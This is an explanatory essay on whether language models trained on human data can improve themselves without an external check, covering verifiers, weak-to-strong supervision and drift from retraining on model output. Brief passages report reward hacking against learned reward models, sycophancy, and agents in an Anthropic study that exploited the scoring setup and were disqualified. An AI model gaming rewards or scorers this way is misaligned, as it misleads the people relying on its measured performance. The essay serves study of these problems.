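# Whether models trained on human-generated data can improve themselves without an external signal

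## The training loop and what counts as an external signal

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Companies train these models on text that people wrote, then adjust them using scores that people or automatic checkers give to their answers. In self-improvement, the model does part of this work itself: it writes new training material, grades it, or both, and a later version of the model learns from the result. How far this can go depends on whether anything besides the model determines which outputs count as right. An external signal is information about whether an output is correct or good that does not come from the model's own outputs or weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). A closed loop is repeated training without any such signal, so the model both produces the answers and judges them.

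### How a language model is made

Developers begin with pretraining, for which they collect an enormous amount of text. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, public code, scientific papers and books as the usual sources. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network computes a probability distribution over the next token, which is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, that add up to one. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the token that the author actually wrote, so a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of one bit and 1/1,024 gives ten. An optimisation algorithm shifts the network's weights a little to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens.

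To produce text, the model draws a token at random according to the distribution, adds it to the text and computes the next distribution. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers on different tries. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it equals −Σ p log₂ p. It is one bit for two equally likely answers, about 0.19 bits if one answer has probability 0.97 and the other 0.03, and zero if a single answer has all the probability. A model with low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, but that answer may be wrong.

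A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model to imitate good responses to example instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many developers use next. People rank alternative answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable while limiting how far the weights can move, so that the model keeps its language ability.

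The scores can also come from a program. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a machine can check, and the update makes successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, without any human examples of reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since revised), the only rewards came from rules that matched final answers, ran code and checked the format. The model reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, for the finished model, the company added thousands of conversational examples at the start and a later round of reinforcement learning to align it with human preferences. Other developers combine several kinds of score in one stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on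 roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with some rewards from automatic checks and some from a language model acting as judge.

### One arithmetic question

In *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, Chojecki (2025) splits every such loop into a generator, which produces attempts; a verifier, which scores them; and an updater, which uses the scores to change the weights. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at 17 × 24. Nine give 398, six give the correct answer, 408, and one gives 418.

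The model produced all sixteen attempts, so the generator is inside the model. A textbook could also supply a worked solution as a training example, which would bring in outside information. The updater is usually an optimisation program written by engineers, although Chojecki also considers the extreme case in which the model proposes the examples or code for its next update. An outside updater doesn't by itself improve the model's arithmetic, because gradient descent contains no information about 17 × 24. Whether the loop has an external signal depends almost entirely on the verifier.

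| Verifier | How it scores the sixteen attempts | Answer it favours | External signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Counts the model's own answers | 398 | No |
| The same model, asked to grade | Computes a verdict from the same weights | Whichever the model finds convincing | No |
| Reward model | Predicts what past raters would have preferred | Depends on the ratings | A stored one, fixed when rating stopped |
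| Calculator | Multiplies | 408 | Yes |
| Teacher | Works out the product | 408 | Yes |

With the same generator and the same updater, the vote makes this model surer of 398 and the calculator moves it towards 408.

A verifier that approves everything is no more useful than no verifier. Chojecki proves this for the standard update, in which each attempt moves the weights in the direction that makes it more probable, in proportion to its score. Let π(y) be the probability of attempt y, and give every attempt the same score c. The expected update is then c · Σ π(y)∇log π(y), which equals c · Σ ∇π(y), or c times the gradient of the total probability. The total is always one, so its gradient is zero. Any particular batch still moves the weights somewhat because the attempts are sampled at random, but with no tendency towards better answers.

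If one model fills all three roles, Chojecki expects the verifier to inherit the generator's blind spots. A model that reached 398 through a faulty habit of carrying digits may well approve 398 when asked. But it could also catch the error by checking divisibility by three. Any multiple of 24 is divisible by three, and 398 is not, because its digits add up to 20. A model that ran this check on its own answers would reject 398 and 418 and keep 408, without using a calculator. The example shows that a closed loop is not useless by definition, though whether real models do this often enough to matter is an empirical question.

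The generator also limits what the model can learn. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes." If none of the sixteen attempts had been 408, the calculator would have had nothing to reward.

### Three kinds of loop

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) doubt that language models can improve themselves without limit by statistical learning alone. Their classification of loops is useful even to readers who don't share that doubt.

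In a closed distributional loop, the current model writes the examples and its successor learns to reproduce them. Nothing in this loop defines what would make the successor better. Its distribution matches its predecessor's except for accidental errors in learning. Over many generations, these errors can lead to model collapse, in which rare content disappears and distortions grow.

In an externally evaluated loop, the model may still generate nearly all the data, but a set of rules, a measurement or a checker selects among the candidates. For example, a chess program can produce every game it learns from, while the rules of chess determine who won. Similarly, if a model writes many versions of a program, timing them shows which runs fastest.

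A mechanism-seeking loop goes further by testing explicit hypotheses, such as equations, programs or causal models. The system builds a hypothesis, derives consequences that it did not simply replay from its training data, and uses observation or formal checking to choose between rival hypotheses. For multiplication, the model would write out a general procedure, apply it to products it has never seen, and check the results with a calculator, where one wrong product would refute the procedure. Zenil and colleagues think that broad self-improvement needs loops like this, because open-ended science has no fixed score in advance. Someone investigating an unfamiliar process has to decide what to measure and which experiments would distinguish between competing explanations.

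The classification has no obvious place for the model that checks its own digit sums. The model filters the examples before its successor trains on them, so the successor does not merely copy the whole distribution, but the filter is not an independent check. Zenil and colleagues discuss this situation and warn that a rising score may then reflect growing internal agreement rather than growing competence. Much of the disagreement about self-improvement concerns this middle case.

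### What a closed system would need

Schaul (2024) is more hopeful in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*. Schaul imagines a system that receives nothing new from the world. An observer outside the system measures the learner's performance but cannot send the result back in, so the learner has to rely on a stand-in for the observer's judgement, such as a reward function or a critic. Improvement then requires feedback, coverage and scale.

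The feedback has to be informative and stay aligned with what the observer cares about for as long as the process runs. Schaul regards this as the hard part. Reinforcement learning can use feedback to correct behaviour but cannot correct the feedback itself, and a learner under pressure to score well will eventually find the flaws in a badly designed critic. Coverage means that the learner's self-generated experience must keep ranging over everything the observer might test. Good feedback does not guarantee coverage, because a critic that always ranks the better answer higher is no help if the learner never produces that answer. Scale means enough computing power and memory. Schaul sets this condition aside, assuming that computing will keep getting cheaper.

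Schaul's worked example is a system for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2024. The system contains a learner that reads and writes mathematics, the proof checker Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a store of lemmas that starts empty. The learner earns a point each time Lean accepts a new proof of a statement in the collection. In the example, it invents, proves and reuses lemmas to prove more and more statements, eventually including the Riemann hypothesis.

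Schaul concedes that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem. The paper's other example, a circle of philosophers who talk undisturbed for millennia, is a harder test because they have no proof checker like Lean. For general language, Schaul finds a flaw in every familiar training signal. Next-token prediction is tied to real text but is a poor match for what people want from a model. Human preferences match by definition, but collecting them means the system is no longer closed. A reward model keeps those preferences inside the system, but the learner can exploit its errors, and it is weak on material unlike what the raters saw. Schaul proposes using many "language games", narrow exchanges with rules and a score, reasoning that a reliable score is easier to write for one narrow game than for language as a whole. The paper leaves open what would judge which games are worth playing.

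Schaul's paper and the one by Zenil and colleagues agree more than their titles suggest about the need for a critic that stays trustworthy. They differ over whether designers could build in a good enough critic at the start.

### Without humans and without an external signal

Schaul's closed system is not a closed loop in the sense defined earlier, because Lean's verdicts do not come from the learner's weights. Such mismatches are common in the literature. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as learning without continuous human supervision, and explicitly allow verifiers, critics and teacher models. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call a loop closed if the system generates, validates and applies its improvements without human review. A system that practises on programming problems with a compiler and a test suite is closed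 by that definition, even though it receives an external signal at every step.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) makes a more useful distinction. It divides the rewards used in training without human labels into intrinsic ones, which come from the model's own confidence or from agreement among its answers, and external ones. Its examples of external rewards rely on tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Finding the integral of a function can be difficult, but testing a proposed answer takes only numerical evaluation at a few points. Similarly, Lean may need only a few seconds to check a proof that took a mathematician years to find.

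He and colleagues add that such checkers stay equally reliable as the model improves. That is true of a proof checker but overstates the reliability of a test suite, which covers only the cases somebody thought to include. They also classify one system's reward as external, although it comes from the system verifying its own proofs. That reward is internal under the definition used so far, because a model computes it from its own weights.

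Human text can supply little external signal. Zenil and colleagues point out that even a large body of real data does little to correct a model if it repeats what the model already represents. Data with no human author, such as a sensor reading or the result of a failed experiment, may correct the model a great deal.

### Three readings of the question

The question of whether a model can improve itself without an external signal has at least three readings. On the weakest, the question is whether a closed loop can make the model better at some tasks after a round or two. The digit-sum check would count as this kind of gain. On a more demanding reading, the question is whether gains can continue round after round without stalling or reversing. On the most demanding, it is whether the system can keep improving across many kinds of task, limited only by computing power, while also improving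 its own standards of evaluation. Chen and colleagues draw a related distinction between bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria. The same experiment can support a yes on the weakest reading and a no on the next, so a headline result is hard to interpret without knowing which reading it addresses.

The unlimited reading matters most for catastrophic risk. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an "explosion" once people could set a machine to work designing a better machine. He gave the argument its familiar form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such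 a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." The argument requires improvements to strengthen the process that produces them. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned this into a question about returns by comparing it to a nuclear pile. If each unit of improvement leads to less than one further unit, progress dies out; if it leads to slightly more than one, progress grows steadily; if it leads to many more, progress explodes. Good assumes that the machine can tell a better design from a worse one, a step that Zenil and colleagues say nobody has specified.

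## Whether human text and human ratings set a ceiling

People commonly give two arguments that training on human data caps a model near human level. The first, that a model pretrained to imitate people cannot surpass them, is mostly wrong. The second, that raters can reward only what they recognise as good and so a model cannot improve beyond what they can judge, is partly right. The part that is right matters for self-improvement, because a model that learned its standards from raters may have the same limits whenever it judges itself.

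### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky disputes the imitation argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer of the list could choose the primes first and multiply them. The model sees the product first, so it would have to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder. A model that guesses digits at random incurs a penalty of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per digit, which is roughly 33 bits for a ten-digit prime. A model that could factor the product would incur almost no penalty. The example shows only that the penalty can keep falling after the model matches the writer, and Yudkowsky does not expect language models to factor large numbers this way.

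Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A person may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes a good understanding of that person, even though making the mistake takes no skill. A lot of text also records things that nobody thought up, such as experimental results, weather measurements, DNA sequences and server logs. A model that predicts these well has learned something about weather or cells, and there is no particular reason for it to stop improving at the level at which people can guess them.

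Yudkowsky goes further and calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Some commenters on the essay objected that this comparison means little without a standard of performance. Nobody could predict internet text almost perfectly, but predicting it tolerably well is much easier, and "being a human" has no top score either. The objection holds against the claim about difficulty but not against his main point about the direction of the training pressure. We can't tell from either argument how far a particular network, with finite data and computing power, will get.

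Models are still getting better at prediction. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the average prediction penalty per token for a series of OpenAI's pretrained models on company code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this penalty fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. But usable skill can also grow without better prediction. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being released almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from later stages of training. The test set was small, so the exact shape of the curve may be unreliable.

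Yudkowsky's essay gives one reason for the difference. An actress who can foresee someone's mistakes will make those mistakes when she plays that person. Similarly, a pretrained model that continues a weak player's chess game should play weak moves, however much it has learned about chess. Producing output better than the sources therefore takes more than accurate prediction, though sometimes very little more.

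### How a crowd beats its members

Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right in both cases, so it is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such experts, the figure is about 98%. The majority is more accurate than any individual expert because the experts err on different questions, so the others tend to outvote each error. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each expert is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

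A model that perfectly imitates a large crowd of the better experts gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every question. If it samples from that distribution, it scores 60%, the same as each expert. If it always takes the most probable answer, it gets nearly every question right. Developers control how strongly the model favors probable answers with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned. At a lower temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to sum to one, so at τ = 0.1 a split of 0.6 to 0.4 becomes about 0.98 to 0.02.

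Today's commercial models are poor evidence on whether a model can surpass its sources by imitation alone. AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, but developers also train such systems on checked answers, so imitation alone may not explain the results. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran a cleaner test with chess. They trained three small networks, each with 50 million weights, to predict the next character in game records from the website Lichess. The first trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The records listed the moves and the result but no ratings, and the networks never received the rules or a view of the board. Each network then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three strengths.

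At a temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always plays its most probable move, the 1000 and 1300 networks both reached a rating of around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points higher is expected to score more than 90% of the points in a match, so the network that learned from the weakest players would have easily beaten the best of them. Most of the gain came from a few positions in each game. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points for the average position, but by more than five for some. This fits the way weak players lose, which is by playing sensibly for a while and then blundering. Different players make different blunders, so choosing the most probable move filters them out.

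At temperature 1, no network surpassed its sources, and Zhang and colleagues prove that none could if every source is equally likely to have written each example. The model's distribution is then the average of theirs, so it earns their average score, which can't exceed the best source's score. The 1500 network also failed to surpass its players, even at low temperature. Zhang and colleagues think its data lacked variety. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that this relation doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. In positions that recurred often, moves did vary less in the data with higher cutoffs. That measurement leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique, so the explanation is plausible but not settled. Zhang and colleagues also say that the networks removed errors but showed no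 sign of abstract reasoning that the players lacked.

### Answers that no single source had

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for gains of other kinds. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, had simulated experts write paragraphs about it, and trained language models on the paragraphs. In one experiment, each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right and erred independently on the rest, yet the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This is possible because the truth can be the most common answer even when most experts are wrong. On a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right name, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones.

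Voting fails when people share a misconception. A model can still recover the truth if people who know a subject write about it more than people who don't. In a second experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and accuracy was close to perfect when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to what they knew. This condition probably holds better for real writing about crystallography than for writing about dieting.

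The hardest test covered facts that no single expert knew. For example, one expert might know where somebody was born, and another which river runs through that town. The model had to name the river that runs through the person's birthplace. It scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. Rephrasing the training paragraphs in varied ways raised this to 37%, and having the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%. This goes beyond cancelling noise, because the model put together an answer that none of its sources could have given, but the result is modest and the setting was very tidy.

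However, large analyses of professional human forecasters often find only a modest advantage for the crowd over a forecaster picked at random, according to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of forecasting by groups of language models. People read the same newspapers and learn from the same textbooks, so their errors overlap. If every expert gets the same 20% of questions wrong because of a common misconception, and their errors on the rest are independent, adding experts pushes the majority's accuracy towards 80% but no higher. That limit depends on the share of questions they all get wrong rather than on their average skill, so it would be the same even if each expert were right only 60% of the time.

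### What a reward model learns from raters

Ratings avoid part of the imitation problem because people can often recognise work that they could not have produced. Many readers who could not write a novel can pick the better of two. If ratings impose a ceiling, it should be the level above which raters can no longer tell better work from worse, which may be well above the level of work they can produce.

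A reward model usually assigns each answer a score, r. Training adjusts the scores so that 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) matches the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B. Equal scores correspond to an even split, and a one-point lead for A corresponds to 73% of raters preferring it. Suppose raters compare a correct proof with one that has a subtle gap. If they can't see the gap, they split evenly, the two proofs get the same score, and training on those scores doesn't favor the correct one. If 60% of raters prefer the flawed proof because it reads more smoothly, it gets a lead of about 0.4. Hiring more raters would only make the estimate of that lead more precise. Pooling ratings removes the raters' individual errors, as it did with the chess players' blunders, but not the errors they share.

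The reward model is also an imperfect copy of the raters. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe learned scores as proxies for the intended objective. They warn that on tasks near or beyond expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors at all. Training hard against a proxy leads to over-optimisation, in which scores keep rising after quality has begun to fall.

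For example, suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the reward model adds an independent error of the same size. One answer in a thousand also contains some trick, perhaps an impressive but irrelevant citation, that earns it a score of 10 even though its quality is average. The system generates a batch of answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

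| Answers in the batch | Expected score of the winner | Expected true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Moderate selection helps, but in a batch of 1,000 answers, the trick appears more often than not and is selected whenever it appears. Reinforcement learning applies similar pressure because it keeps making high-scoring answers more probable, and judging by the scores alone, training would seem to be going very well. Partly for this reason, developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference version, and they may collect fresh human ratings of the new outputs.

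Flattery (sycophancy) can arise even when the reward model accurately reflects human preferences. If people tend to like answers that agree with them, an accurate reward model scores agreement highly and the language model learns to agree. A rater who believes a false claim may mark down the answer that corrects it, and a better reward model would reproduce that preference more faithfully. A more accurate reward model can therefore reduce over-optimisation, but flattery calls for better-informed raters or some check other than their approval.

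### When the supervisor is the weaker party

In practice, a model has what it learned in pretraining as well as the raters' verdicts, so it may be able to avoid repeating the raters' mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. They then measured the share of the performance gap between the small model and this copy that the weakly supervised model recovered. If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 80% with correct labels and 70% with weak ones, the share is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or one half.

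The large models beat their supervisors in almost every case, but the margin varied widely. Across 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered around half of the gap when its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, it was usually about 10% and hardly ever above 20%. Reward models perform this last task, so the method did worst on the task most relevant to the argument that human ratings set a ceiling.

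A student model can outperform the supervisor it copies when data is limited, because pretraining has already given it a good representation of the task, so it learns the general pattern in the labels before it learns the mistakes. With unlimited data, it would reproduce the supervisor's labels perfectly and recover nothing. Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. They also saw students begin to imitate the supervisor. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the preference task often rose at first and then dropped before the student had finished one pass through the data. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the label, helped a great deal on the language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the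 largest student, it raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

On this account, a weak supervisor draws out knowledge that the student already has. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their results too optimistic. The pretraining text contained plenty of human-level work on such tasks, but there might be no such examples for abilities beyond any person's. Future models will also have been trained on an enormous amount of human judgement, so they may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied those of a small network.

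### Later results on weak judges

Theory since then has mostly supported this reading. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces its main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher needs to generalise well and to be calibrated, meaning that the labels it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Training for too long on weak labels harms the student. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, since a student can also disagree with its teacher because it is wrong.

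*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with very few problems, noisy rewards, or rewards that the model supplies itself. In successful runs, training reward and performance on other tests rose together for a long time. When training reward quickly reached its maximum, the model had memorised instead. The outcome could be predicted beforehand from whether the model's written steps supported its final answers, but not from the variety of those answers. Fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning was necessary for success under weak supervision, so much of the explanation again lies in what the model had learned before the weak signal arrived.

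*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) reports by far the highest recovery. The teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing their own methods and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. Several of the agents' methods treat the teacher's labels as unreliable. One estimates from features of each example how likely the teacher is to be wrong, and combines that estimate with the student's initial prediction. Another discards the half of the examples whose labels fit worst with the way the student already groups similar texts.

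How well these methods transferred depended on the student model. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code. Another leading method recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened performance in code. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's reliance on the student's untrained predictions, which were much worse for code. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of eliciting the model's preferences was too crude, and they do not regard the failure as fundamental.

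A more basic reason for caution about the 97% is that, although each student learned from a weak teacher, the agents searching for a way to train it had an external signal throughout. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against those labels. The result shows that very good methods exist for this task, but not that anyone could have found them without scores based on the correct labels. The agents also exploited the scoring. In mathematics, one skipped the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer, and in coding, one ran the programs against tests and used the results. The researchers disqualified both entries.

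### Where text and ratings both fail

Models trained on human text or human ratings can exceed average human skill. They are limited by errors that their sources share and by differences in quality that raters cannot see. Weak-to-strong training can overcome a rater's mistakes when the model has already learned better from another source, but it is much less able to do so when writers and raters hold the same false belief. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid. A language model trained on the medical literature of 1980 and rated by physicians would very likely have done the same, and more articles and more physicians would have made it more confident. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren changed the answer by growing a bacterium from patients' stomachs. A model can learn from results like theirs once they are in its training text, even while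 most of the literature still disagrees, but someone has to obtain them first.

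## How far training resembles evolution in a biological population

A familiar argument from biology holds that a line of models would need outside evidence, of the kind that Marshall and Warren obtained, to improve. Organisms in a population vary, and some variants leave more offspring than others in their environment, so over many generations the population comes to fit that environment. If no variant has an advantage, the population changes at random and loses variety. Models that learn from their predecessors' output also vary and inherit traits. Without an external signal, nothing favours the better variants, so a line of models should drift rather than improve.

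Geneticists worked out the mathematics of drift about a century ago, and under simple assumptions it applies exactly to retraining a model on its own output. It doesn't settle whether such a model can improve, because a model that judges its own output introduces some selection, and training differs from biological reproduction in ways that affect the conclusion.

### Retraining as random drift

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) treats a model's knowledge as a list of items (facts, skills or ways of behaving), each with a probability. To produce the next generation, the simulation draws n samples from the parent model and sets each item's probability in the child to its frequency in those samples. An item with a probability of 0.30 that turns up in 33 of 100 samples has a probability of 0.33 in the child. This is the Wright-Fisher process, the standard model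 of a population in which no variant has an advantage.

The model that answered 17 × 24 sixteen times gave 398 nine times, 408 (the right answer) six times and 418 once. Suppose each successor learns from sixteen unfiltered answers by its predecessor. The answer 418 has a 36% chance of vanishing in the first round ((15/16)¹⁶), and once it vanishes no successor can produce it. Eventually only one answer remains. Each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting share, so 37.5% of such lines of successors end up always right and the rest always wrong. Average accuracy across many lines stays at 37.5%, even though each model grows more certain. Chojecki's proof about a verifier that approves everything is the same result for gradient training, where the weights move randomly with no average direction.

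Geneticists measure diversity as H = 1 − Σp², the probability that two random draws differ. Two draws from a child model come from the same one of its n training samples with probability 1/n, in which case they match. Otherwise they are equivalent to two separate draws from the parent, which differ with the parent's probability. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation, leaving H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ after t generations. Half the diversity disappears in about 11 generations with 16 samples, about 138 with 200 samples, and almost 700,000 with a million. Sampling alone would reduce overall diversity too slowly to notice at the scale of real training sets.

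Rare items are at risk of being lost much sooner. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies the same process to text. A word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M sampled tokens with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. If the word makes up one token in 10,000, a batch of 20,000 should contain it twice on average, but the chance that it is absent is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. The process has no bias against the word, since its expected frequency in the next generation equals its current one. But once the frequency reaches zero, a model that only copies frequencies can never produce the word again. Real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word can reappear, although a sufficiently improbable one is effectively gone.

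Phrases are rarer than the words in them, so they tend to disappear first. To illustrate this, Riis trained a simple model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Riis then trained it on its own output for ten generations of 120,000 tokens each. Unusual two-word contexts disappeared, so the model had to use shorter ones, and the prose became more generic while staying fairly fluent.

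### How much real data stops the drift

A small island population can keep its genetic variety if a few migrants arrive each generation. Gilestro treats real data like those migrants. Each generation of a model learns from n samples of the previous generation's output plus m samples of real data that have passed a check. Diversity then settles at a fixed share of the real data's diversity, which is close to 2m/(2m + 1) when m is much smaller than n.

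The formula comes from tracing two samples back through their ancestors. In any generation, their lines of descent meet in a single sample with probability of about 1/n, and one of them reaches a real sample with probability of about 2m/n. The two samples are identical if their lines meet before either reaches real data; otherwise, they are as likely to differ as two random draws from the real world. Reaching real data is 2m times as likely as meeting, so it happens first with probability 2m/(2m + 1), which does not depend on n. One real sample per generation preserves 67% of the diversity, and ten preserve 95%, whether the model generates 200 samples or two million.

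Gilestro concludes that the number of real samples matters, rather than their share. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb of one migrant per generation. But a particular rare item can still be lost when overall diversity is high. An item with frequency p appears in a batch of m real samples with probability about 1 − e^(−mp), so keeping it requires m to be around 1/p or more.

| Real samples per generation | Overall diversity kept in the long run | Chance that the batch contains a one-in-10,000 item |
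|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 30,000 | over 99.99% | 95% |

Even a rare item that enters the pool can disappear again when the next generation samples from it. It helps to choose real data that covers the knowledge at risk of being lost. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and allocated the same number of real samples in two ways. Using them all on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading them over all ten preserved 7%. A developer worried about a model's Icelandic would do better to add Icelandic text than general text.

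Zenil and colleagues ask whether the share of real data can shrink towards zero without the lineage drifting away from the true distribution. In their model, each generation is a mixture of a fraction α of the true distribution and 1 − α of the previous model, so the starting error is multiplied by 1 − α each time. The error eventually disappears if the fractions add up to infinity, even if they become tiny. With fractions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the error remains after 99 generations. With 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the fractions have a finite sum, and half of the original error remains permanently.

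That calculation ignores sampling noise. Zenil and colleagues add a condition that is sufficient in their model to remove the noise also, which is that the sample size multiplied by α must grow without limit. This product is the expected number of real samples per generation, or m in Gilestro's formula, where a fixed m leaves a permanent shortfall. If both conditions hold, m keeps growing and the error disappears.

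The share of real data still affects how quickly errors shrink. Ten real samples among two million make up 0.0005% of the training set, so more than 99% of an initial error would remain after a thousand generations. Gilestro's 95% describes a lineage after far more generations than any developer will run. For a lineage of five or ten models, the number of copies of each rare item is a more useful guide than long-run diversity.

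### Selection, and what it favours

People publish some texts and discard others, and search engines and data-cleaning programs filter what remains. Riis adds this selection to the model by having writers look several words ahead before choosing the next one. Riis also distinguishes two ways of deciding what enters the public record.

Under descriptive publication, the record includes whatever the writers typically produce. Riis proves that any stable state is then shallow, meaning that a model that sees only short stretches of text can reproduce the whole record's statistics, so looking ahead no longer brings any benefit. Under normative publication, text is more likely to enter the record if it meets a standard such as correctness or novelty. If the standard requires structure that short-range statistics can't produce, that structure survives. In an artificial language of five symbols,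 Riis measured the gap in bits between the published text and what a model limited to short stretches would write. The gap fell almost to zero under descriptive publication and settled at a positive value under normative publication.

The theorem assumes a standard but doesn't require it to be true. A guild of astrologers that published only horoscopes following its rules would also preserve deep structure. Filters also don't always improve the text. When Riis let the Conan Doyle model favour continuations that it could keep extending from familiar contexts, it retained those contexts for longer but became more repetitive. Filtering for finished work, such as polished proofs, also removes the failed attempts from which a later model might learn how to search.

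Gilestro simulated selection by a standard that comes from the population itself. Sixty agents evolved for 80 generations, each scored on a blend of its true fitness and its agreement with the others. When agreement was the only criterion, the population converged on a confident but wrong consensus. Gilestro acknowledges that this outcome is built in, since a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement. The simulation does show that even strong selection can fail to improve true fitness.

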